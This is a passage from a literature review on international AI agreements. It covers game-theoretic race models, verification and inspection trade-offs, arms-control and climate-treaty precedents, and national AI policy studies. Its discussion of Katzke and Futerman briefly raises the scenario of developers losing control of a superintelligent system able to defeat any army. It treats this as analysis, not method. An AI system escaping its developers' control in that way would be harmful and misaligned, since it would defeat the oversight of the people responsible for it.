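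This date is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring. At half the baseline cost, the required window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement holds until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheating state to catch up before the leader restarts. At double the cost, the required window is 13.79 months, which is longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the states never sign. The last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding or compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

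Gan also finds that the agreement lasts longer, until month 25.5, if the treaty commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader. Cooperation then becomes safer and its payoff rises from 2.5 to about 2.6, while the payoff from breaking out stays the same. This makes the states less tempted to cheat and willing to give up more to prevent cheating. A limit on the number of chips should also help, since growing compute shortens the window, but Gan does not model such a treaty.

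These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The model also depends on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

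Gan's most important omission is the security risk of being inspected. The verification cost includes the resources that monitoring uses, but it should also include the harm from exposing secrets. The agreement becomes impossible from the start once the cost per unit of monitoring passes 47, about 74% above the baseline, so a government would refuse to sign if it feared the loss of its secrets even three-quarters as much as the expense of inspection.

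### Why similar rivals find it harder

Gan finds that an agreement is harder to reach between equals than between unequal rivals, even though neither equal would have to accept second place. This is because a follower that depends on the leader's discoveries slows down as it catches up, whereas one with plenty of its own compute does not. In the table below, the follower is always six months behind.

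| Share of the follower's early progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. If monitoring cost half the baseline price, the two states could begin an agreement, because 4.4 months is longer than the 3.45 months required at that price. Cheaper monitoring therefore extends an agreement between unequal states, but for nearly equal states it determines whether any agreement is possible.

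If the two states are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, and the agreement's duration depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If the lead must be 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, no agreement is possible.

These results complicate the case for holding a rival back. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's initial catch-up time, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Chip export controls and tighter laboratory security slow diffusion and research growth, so they would give the leader more time to respond to a breach. But a stronger leader might also expect to win a larger share of control in a race. If its share rises from 50% to 55%, the follower gains less from cooperation, and the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. Gan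 does not link the two effects, so the model does not show which would be larger.

### The danger of winning

Gan assumes that a state would rather break out than cooperate. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) deny this for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They were answering calls for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which a commission of the US Congress had recommended for advanced AI in 2024. They argue from the premises of those who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their survival.

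They argue that, on these premises, the United States would face three dangers. China or Russia would see the project as a threat to its own nuclear deterrent, and might attack the data centres before the work was finished or steal the model to keep pace. If the project succeeded, its developers might lose control of a system that is assumed to be able to defeat any army, including their own country's. If they kept control, the few people in charge would hold decisive power over the rest of the country, so the United States could win the race and stop being a democracy.

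Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. Their text implies that a state gets 2 if it advances alone and 0 if it alone holds back, although their table swaps these two figures. Using the figures implied by the text, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. They therefore expect a treaty to survive even if verification is far from perfect.

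Gan's formulas show which belief separates the two games. The payoff from breaking out depends on *p*, the probability of catastrophe when one state advances alone:

5 × (1 − p) − 0.8

This falls below 2.5, the payoff from cooperation, once *p* exceeds 34%. Changing only the risks in Gan's baseline gives the following results:

| Risk if one state advances | Risk if both advance | Cooperate | Break out | Race | Wait | Kind of game |
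|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance problem |
| 20% | 60% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |

A government that raises its estimate for a lone advance from 20% to 40% no longer wants to cheat on a rival that complies, but it may still break the agreement for fear that the rival will. With the payoffs in the second row, it needs to be at least 67% confident that the rival will comply to keep the agreement itself, compared with 11% under Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

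In the last row, only the danger of a two-sided race has gone up. Game theorists call this situation Chicken. Each state wants to advance if the other gives way, but would rather give way than have both advance. The threat to restart after a breach is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Gan ran into this problem when using the AI Futures Project's own estimates of danger, which put the risk of catastrophe from a full-speed race at 80%. The threat became credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement could then last only until month 10.4. Governments may therefore need to believe that winning the race alone would be dangerous, as well as that a two-sided race would be disastrous.

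Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, which weakens their argument. In one of their examples, the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if the United States does not at 20%. It regards Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, so it builds the system. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Verification would have to be very good to provide that confidence, and weak verification is enough only for governments that already think the technology is very dangerous to its owner.

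A shared scientific assessment therefore matters more than its lack of obligations suggests. If it raised both governments' estimates of the danger of advancing alone, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem.

### What would bring a leader in

A state that expects to win has less reason to sign than its rival. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of hardware guarantees, used a simple test to find out when it would sign anyway. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. A state prefers the agreement if

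value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

They considered it reasonable to value winning at no more than 1.5 and to put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 10% or more. They cited a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers for the second figure, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. At 1.5 and 10%, a state keeps the agreement unless cheating would give it more than a 74% chance of winning.

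The same test applies to a state that has not yet signed, with its present chance of winning in place of a cheat's. Aarne and Petrie argue that a leader with an 80% chance might still join. Their own example narrowly fails to support this, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08. The claim does hold for slightly greater danger, as their formula shows:

| Leader's chance of winning | Risk above which it joins, if winning is worth 1.5 | Risk above which it joins, if winning is worth 2 |
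|---|---|---|
| 60% | Any risk | 17% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 95% | 30% | 47% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

If winning is worth 1.5 and an agreement is worth 1, even a state certain of victory would sign if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above a third. The trailing state can also offer the leader a side payment. A leader with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe values the race at about 1.22, so a concession worth a little more than 0.22 would persuade it to sign.

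Like Katzke and Futerman, Aarne and Petrie treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. They admit this is probably wrong, because a state would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is less bad than catastrophe, racing is more attractive and the leader is harder to recruit than the table suggests.

AI chips could have a built-in processor that either reports how the chip is used or blocks forbidden uses, and the choice affects how stable an agreement is. Chips that report would expose a breach quickly, so a state that cheated would gain only a small lead. But if the agreement then collapsed, every state could immediately use its chips for forbidden work. Chips that block would prevent ordinary cheating, but a state that found a flaw in them could pull far ahead while its rivals were still restricted.

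The offer can also come from the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The laggard gives up its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the deal, both race until one reaches transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the game. Under the deal, the laggard gets a stream of tested technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

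Whether this works depends on the gap between them. Stafford and Trager measured it in discoveries and found what they call a Goldilocks effect when the everyday benefits of AI are moderately high. In one example, the results were as follows:

- With a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning and refuses the deal.
- With a gap of 2, both states prefer the deal to a race.
- With a gap of 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would stop sharing.

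The pattern changes with the benefits of ordinary AI progress. If they are low, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without any deal. If they are very high, the states race whatever the gap. High stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, no deal was possible at any gap, because the leader had too little to fear from a race to keep sharing.

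They also compared sharing with paying the laggard. Regular payments to a laggard that does no research can sustain a deal for some parameter values, including some where sharing cannot. But the gap then grows with each new discovery, which weakens the laggard's threat to resume research. If the laggard would give up the race once it fell far enough behind, the leader could then stop paying without setting off a race. When discoveries come quickly, the laggard can see that point approaching and would break the deal first. The leader foresees this, so neither signs. A single large payment also fails unless some authority can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and then race. Sharing preserves the laggard's ability to re-enter the race, so it can succeed where regular payments fail, provided the breakthrough is far off. For some parameter values, sharing survived even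 when the leader could not see whether the laggard was doing secret research, especially when the breakthrough was far off or accidents would do serious damage.

However, the bargain requires the laggard to let its rival win. If a government sees a rival's transformative AI as a threat to its survival, as Katzke and Futerman assume, a supply of older discoveries is poor compensation for losing. The result is more plausible for advances that give the winner a large advantage without threatening the laggard's survival.

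Sharing also requires the two governments to agree on how far apart they are. A laggard that is two discoveries behind but believes it is only one behind will refuse a deal that would suit both states. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied this kind of problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Gan says they solved for rivals' safety choices under different information about national capabilities, and examined how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk.

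### Ordinary regulation

Most AI rules concern products already on sale, and a company that breaks them does not put its government in a position to dominate the world. Lancieri and two co-authors, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, described the politics of such rules as a game between governments and companies. It has no numerical payoffs and proceeds in three steps:

1. A government regulates conduct inside its borders, where enforcement is cheapest.
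2. Companies comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allows fair use, and also offered the service to readers in Europe.
3. The government tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. The US Congress extended its law in 2018, after a court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe.

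Competition between countries changes the second and third steps. A company that moves to evade rules can share the profits with its new host through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules lax. Lancieri and his co-authors call this regulatory capture and cite Ireland, which attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation while other EU members bore part of the cost. Governments can also write rules that favour their own industry and keep foreign products out. When many countries extend their laws abroad, companies face conflicting duties and may have to build a separate product for each market.

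The outcome depends on how far governments' preferences diverge and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere:

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Rules differ, but adapting a product is cheap | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Differences are expensive and governments can bridge them | Review of international mergers |
| One state's rule spreads (the "Brussels effect") | Companies prefer a single product and other governments do not insist on their own rules | Apple's worldwide adoption of USB-C chargers after an EU mandate |
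| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | The departure of Google and Meta from China |

For AI, Lancieri and his co-authors predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation. They think too much is at stake for other countries to let the United States or the EU set the rules. Some governments may care enough about relative gains to accept worse AI at home in exchange for an advantage over their rivals. In a shorter account for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect states to guard their independence in compute and training data, and to cooperate, mostly within blocs of friendly countries, where common rules bring economic benefits.

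This resembles Drezner's rival standards, but companies now affect the result. They bear much of the divergence cost when rules conflict, so they may lobby for harmonisation. They may also lobby for shallow common rules that require very little of them, and Lancieri and colleagues regard this as the greatest risk.

The prediction is hard to test because almost any diplomatic record would contain some fragmentation and some cooperation. The conditions in the table are more useful because they imply that governments will harmonise a technical rule sooner than a rule on political speech, even if conflicting versions of each rule cost companies the same amount.

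### Shared results and disputed assumptions

Models of the AI race show that rivals could agree, but none shows that they will. In Gan's game, both states may still race even when a treaty is feasible and would leave both better off. The same is true in an assurance problem, and Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on the threat of a race. An agreement therefore requires both good terms and each government's expectation that the other will keep them.

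Another result common to the models is that inspectors can deter cheating without catching every breach, provided that states expect to lose more by cheating than they would gain. How quickly inspectors must detect a breach depends on how soon the cheating state would gain a decisive lead. This standard is easier to meet than certainty, but it assumes that governments will accept a calculated risk to their own security. Stein doubted that they would when a single failure could be fatal.

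The models differ most on what happens to a state that advances alone. Katzke and Futerman expect it to face war, loss of control or domestic tyranny, so they conclude that restraint is attractive and needs little verification. In Gan's model, that state gets a payoff of 3.2, and the treaty then depends on the cost of monitoring. Aarne and Petrie's results also depend on how much a state gains by winning. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state will cheat once doing so gives it a 74% chance of victory if winning is worth 1.5, but a 56% chance is enough if winning is worth 2.

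They also differ on the effect of a wide gap between rivals. For Gan, it gives the leader time to respond to a breach, whereas for Stafford and Trager, it removes the leader's reason to offer anything. Both effects could operate at once, and a wider gap would then make the leader better able to police an agreement while reducing its need for one.

Nobody has measured how much winning is worth, how dangerous it is for one state to advance alone, or how long a lead must be to be decisive. A US official who thinks a lone advance has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and a Chinese official who puts the chance at 40% would see different expected payoffs in the same negotiation. These estimates matter much less in ordinary regulation, because the rules are public, breaches are usually easier to see, and talks fail mainly because governments want different rules.

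## What past agreements on dangerous technologies and pollution show

In past arms control talks, states often worried more about the secrets inspectors might learn than about the expense of monitoring, which Gan's model counts. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this worry as the main reason states seldom limit their weapons, even though the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let the other side inspect.

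### Why inspections can defeat an agreement

Their argument concerns two states. B could arm, and A wants to stop it:

1. Without a deal, B arms to improve its bargaining position, and A may respond with weapons of its own, sanctions or war. Both would be better off if B refrained and A made concessions in return.
2. B will keep such a deal only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating. This is the transparency requirement.
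3. If A's own spies and satellites see enough, the two states can make a deal without inspections.
4. If they do not, B has to let inspectors in. People looking for banned weapons may also learn where B's other forces are and how to attack them.
5. A must still prefer keeping the deal to exploiting what it has learned. This is the security requirement. When any inspection good enough to reassure A would also leave B open to attack, no deal is possible.

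In the formal model, an attempt to arm costs B an amount k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. B complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value that a deal saves by preventing arming and conflict. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. The left side is the largest reward that A can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that A learns of B's attempt to arm. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

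Suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 in total, using invented numbers. A conflict now would leave A with 5 and B with 3, while a newly armed B could secure 8. Then S is 2 and G is 5. If λ is 20%, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, A needs a 31% chance of detecting an attempt. Suppose also that A cannot detect an attempt without inspections, and that inspecting B gives A a military advantage at B's expense that grows in proportion to the chance of detection.

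| A's advantage if detection were certain | Detection that A needs | Most detection that B can safely allow | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 35% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 41% | 56% | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 4 | 61% | 28% | No |

In the lower rows of the table, B is more exposed, so it would do worse in a conflict and has more to gain from arming. A therefore needs more detection. In the top row, inspectors learn only whether B is complying, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is then always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

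The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would see. Plants that produce nuclear material are large, slow and few, so inspectors can watch them without access to the rest of the country. Turning that material into a bomb is a small job that a state could do at many military bases, so inspectors enforcing a ban on that step alone would need access that is far more dangerous to grant.

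### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three arms races. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could not rely on its own intelligence about Iraq, which had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Reliable inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid his weapons and protected him. But the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On tapes captured later, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspectors posed to the regime, and nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

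Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspections. Armies and air forces could expand with less warning, because states could quickly call up conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military use. Allied supervision of Germany had shown that inspectors could police limits on armies and air forces, but Britain refused to admit inspectors. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that if inspectors revealed "the bareness of the cupboard", France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

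Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. Negotiators settled on narrower access and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

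The INF case is the most persuasive, because the same two rivals moved from refusal to agreement as the inspections became less revealing. But Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power also changed Soviet policy in those years, so the new procedures may not fully explain the agreement. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no Iraq war without the trade-off, which assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied an American government that also wanted Saddam gone. They note that the three arms races account for almost 40% of global military spending over two centuries, but this figure reflects the size of the cases and gives little indication of how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

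### Telling military from civilian use

Two properties of a technology help explain when the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy is severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and the harder this is, the more monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and wider use exposes more unrelated secrets to inspectors.

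States have armed themselves with about 24 distinct technologies in the modern era. Some of these changed over time, which gives 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to tell | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States agreed limits with several kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States often agreed limits but avoided inspections or confined them to certain places and times. |
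| Military use is hard to tell | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Half produced agreements, and nuclear inspections became intrusive. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. |

Space technology moved from one group to another as it developed. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses and military ones were fairly easy to recognise, so the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, the same spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans could not prove that it was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that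 nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose other military and civilian secrets.

Soviet missiles and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In 1964 they used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and looked different from space rockets. This change is another possible explanation for the success of SALT. Satellites were improving over the same period, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone how much each change contributed.

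The four groups fit the record well, but the ratings require judgement by people who already know how the talks ended. They also omit components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors and electricity, which AI resembles more than it resembles a battleship. Placing AI on the two scales therefore means extending them beyond the cases that support them:

| | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? |
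|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Seldom. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, but the same chips can train a medical model or a targeting model. | Very widely, although only a few sites can train frontier models. |
| AI models | Hardly at all. One model can find flaws in software in order to repair them or to attack through them. | Very widely, so access could expose commercial and military secrets together. |
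| Military applications | It varies. Other navies can watch how an unmanned ship behaves, but they cannot see the software in a missile. | From a single task, such as nuclear early warning, to general logistics. |

Models belong in the group with the worst record, and so do chips if a rule tries to limit only their military use. A cap on total compute avoids this problem because inspectors would not need to know what the chips were for. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites as a precedent several Cold War treaties that limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because missiles were easier to observe than warheads.

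A broad cap also restricts legitimate use. Coe and Vaynman write that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have greatly harmed their civilian economies. A general cap on compute would likewise make an agreement easier to verify but require states to give up more legitimate uses.

### Which weapons states give up

Governments must also want a limit. CNAS examined attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison onwards and attributed their success or failure to how desirable and how feasible each limit was. A limit is more desirable when the weapon seems horrible or destabilising relative to its military value. It is more feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it in practice, others can check that they do, and few states have to agree.

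A weapon's military value usually matters most in whether states agree to restrict it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons because those are less decisive in war. The ban on permanently blinding lasers still allows lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy, so armies gave up little by accepting it. The clarity of the rules also matters. Rules that let submarines and bombers attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime, while complete bans have generally lasted longer. The complicated missile treaties of the Cold War are exceptions, but they involved only two parties and applied in peacetime.

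In the cases CNAS studied, whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference to whether states held back. Fear of retaliation mattered more. Germany used poison gas extensively during the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas. CNAS also counts the tacit restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union over anti-satellite weapons as a success, even though their formal talks failed. A list of signed treaties therefore understates how much restraint there has been.

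New weapons are especially hard to define. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. CNAS concludes that early bans last longer when they address what a weapon is intended to do. A rule that defines dangerous AI by the amount of compute used in training has the same weakness as the rule on projectiles, because developers may find another way to reach the same capability.

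*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready military substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a counterexample, because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, as British analysts said at the time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is not one either, because it limited defences that hardly worked. The United States withdrew once such defences began to look practical.

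Three other agreements test the claim harder:

- The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of effective missiles under intrusive inspections. But both sides kept missiles on aircraft and ships as well as longer-range ones on land, so they had substitutes.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 binds the major powers and provides for inspections. Gas is useful in battle, if only because it forces troops to fight in masks, but modern armies have other ways to achieve their aims.
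- The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the number, size and guns of battleships, then the main measure of naval power. Cruisers, submarines and aircraft could do only part of their work.

The naval treaty is the best counterexample, although it let every party keep a fleet and the system broke down in the 1930s. The claim is also hard to refute, because one can nearly always find a substitute in hindsight. It holds as a tendency but is too strong as a rule. Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that their list of treaties since the mid-nineteenth century contains no precedent for verified limits that would constrain major powers. This is true only of limits on development, since the INF and Strategic Arms Reduction (START) treaties imposed verified limits on existing weapons.

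Great powers have been more willing to restrict other states than themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states kept their weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that a tenth nuclear power changes the military balance much less than the first did, so cheating brings less advantage. They explain the START treaties similarly, saying that additional warheads had little value once each superpower could retaliate after any attack. Nobody knows whether the value of better AI models will level off in this way.

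### What the treaty bodies can do

An agreement also needs people to run it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements by their purpose, powers, governance and handling of violations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the strongest formal powers. Any member can request an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's council can stop the inspection.

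Giving inspectors access does not guarantee enforcement. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency also reports violations to the Security Council and cannot impose penalties itself. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before the agency had discovered it. Sanctions and negotiation led to a deal in 2015, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran then reduced its compliance.

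Agreements can also fail for reasons unrelated to the weapons. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, makes every decision by consensus. Russia has blocked updates to the control lists, and the other members cannot expel it, so some have introduced their own controls. A body with the same rules would struggle to keep a list of dangerous AI capabilities up to date.

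The Biological Weapons Convention relies on voluntary reports. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments understood the programme only after two scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Experts began to study ways to verify compliance in 1991, but the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the American ambassador argued that a violator could still hide work in facilities it did not have to declare, and the United States also feared that the protocol could expose proprietary information.

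The United States judged the proposed checks too weak to expose cheating and too intrusive for its own laboratories and companies. Closer inspection would meet the first objection but worsen the second, as one would expect where the trade-off between detection and secrecy is severe. The chemical industry had similar secrets, but it helped shape inspection rules that protected them. Commercial secrecy therefore makes verification harder but does not always prevent it.

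### Ozone and climate

Environmental treaties involve fewer issues of military secrecy and show more clearly how negotiators can change states' incentives to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every UN member eventually joined.

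The richest countries had a strong reason to act anyway. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. CFCs had a limited set of uses, such as refrigeration, aerosols and foam, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes within a few years.

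Other countries needed different incentives. Members stopped buying CFCs, and later products that contained them, from countries outside the treaty, so each new member made it more expensive to stay out. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, but China and India still held back. In 1990, richer members created a fund (a "side payment" in coalition theory) to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

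The climate treaties had fewer of these advantages:

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Close at hand for most uses | Few cheap replacements for fossil fuels | Cheaper solar and wind power, but some industries still lack good options |
| Trade restrictions on outsiders | Yes | No | No |
| Payments to poorer states | A fund for the extra cost of compliance | Credits for projects that reduced emissions | Climate finance, with a goal of $100 billion a year |
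| Effect on the cost of joining | Joining became cheap and staying out expensive | Industrialised states faced high costs and could stay out without penalty | Joining is cheap because each state sets its own target |

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries but none for China or India. Before negotiators had finished the text, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty on such terms, and the United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement because it let each government decide how much to cut, but the agreement therefore required less of them. Even so, the United States has announced its withdrawal twice.

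The Montreal Protocol's success depended on CFC substitutes and large health benefits as well as on its design. The substitutes and benefits came first, and the trade rules and the fund then brought in states for which those were not enough. The trade restrictions would have been harder to sustain against countries that could not do without CFCs. Verification was also relatively easy, because banned gases remain in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one CFC. A year later they traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

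### How far the precedents apply to AI

All these studies draw on the same few agreements, such as SALT, the INF Treaty, the naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention, so when they reach similar conclusions, they are relying partly on the same evidence. Many of the cases date from when two superpowers dominated arms control. The cases also leave out ideas that governments thought too hopeless to discuss, a selection effect that Fearon describes. They can show that something is possible, as the INF Treaty did for intrusive inspections between enemies, but they cannot establish how likely an AI treaty is or prove that an unprecedented one must fail.

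AI differs from the older technologies in ways that mostly make limits harder to enforce. CNAS notes that a state could change an AI system with a software update after inspectors leave, whereas a state that wants more battleships has to build them. Private companies own most of the leading models, so inspections would expose business secrets as well as military ones. The Montreal Protocol replaced one chemical with another that did the same job, but a limit on AI training would restrict the capability that buyers want, and no safer product yet supplies it.

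Two differences between AI and these earlier cases are more encouraging. Katzke and Futerman fear that states could lose control of AI, which could give them a reason for restraint that the naval powers lacked, since a battleship did not threaten the navy that owned it. The most advanced chips also depend on a few suppliers, which could help states enforce an agreement. In 2020 the United States was able to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the manufacturers used American equipment. But CNAS warns that export controls push the excluded country to build its own chip industry, so using them against a rival may make them less effective for enforcing a later agreement.

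## What national policies and stated positions show about interests and values

Researchers have mostly used official documents to study what governments want from AI. Treaties on missiles and CFCs are poor evidence of this. Researchers disagree about how far apart states are, partly because they read different documents and measured similarity in different ways.

### Shared priorities in regional forums

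The strongest evidence of convergence comes from *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from the Bennett School at Cambridge. It covers 327 documents that four forums published between 2015 and 2024: 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. A language model did an initial sort of the text into themes. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections among them. All four forums had the same ten priorities, including the digital economy, education, work, gender equality and climate policy.

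The forums differ in their methods. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under supervision, while the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence, meaning that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes, and conclude that states can cooperate without identical rules. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) extended the claim to the UN, the OECD, the WTO and NATO. On transparency, he found that APEC relies on officials to approve AI-assisted decisions, whereas ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them.

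These methods are less equivalent than Turobov suggests. A woman who is told that an AI system rejected her loan application learns something she would not learn from an internal approval procedure. Some of the policies also conflict. The African Union wants sovereignty over African data, while APEC promotes the flow of data across borders, so a company may be unable to satisfy both. The ten themes are also very broad, and none is specifically about testing models, reporting accidents or limiting development. The convergence is therefore better evidence for agreement on capacity building than for agreement on frontier AI.

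### Two maps of national strategies

National documents show more of the differences. In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu compared 60 sets of documents, covering 53 countries, the EU and six UN or UN-associated organisations. They used topic modelling, which treats a topic as a group of words that tend to occur together and a document as a mixture of topics. For example, one strategy might be 70% about start-ups and 30% about public services. They built thousands of models so that the results would not depend on a single arbitrary setting, then merged 2,400 candidate topics into 18.

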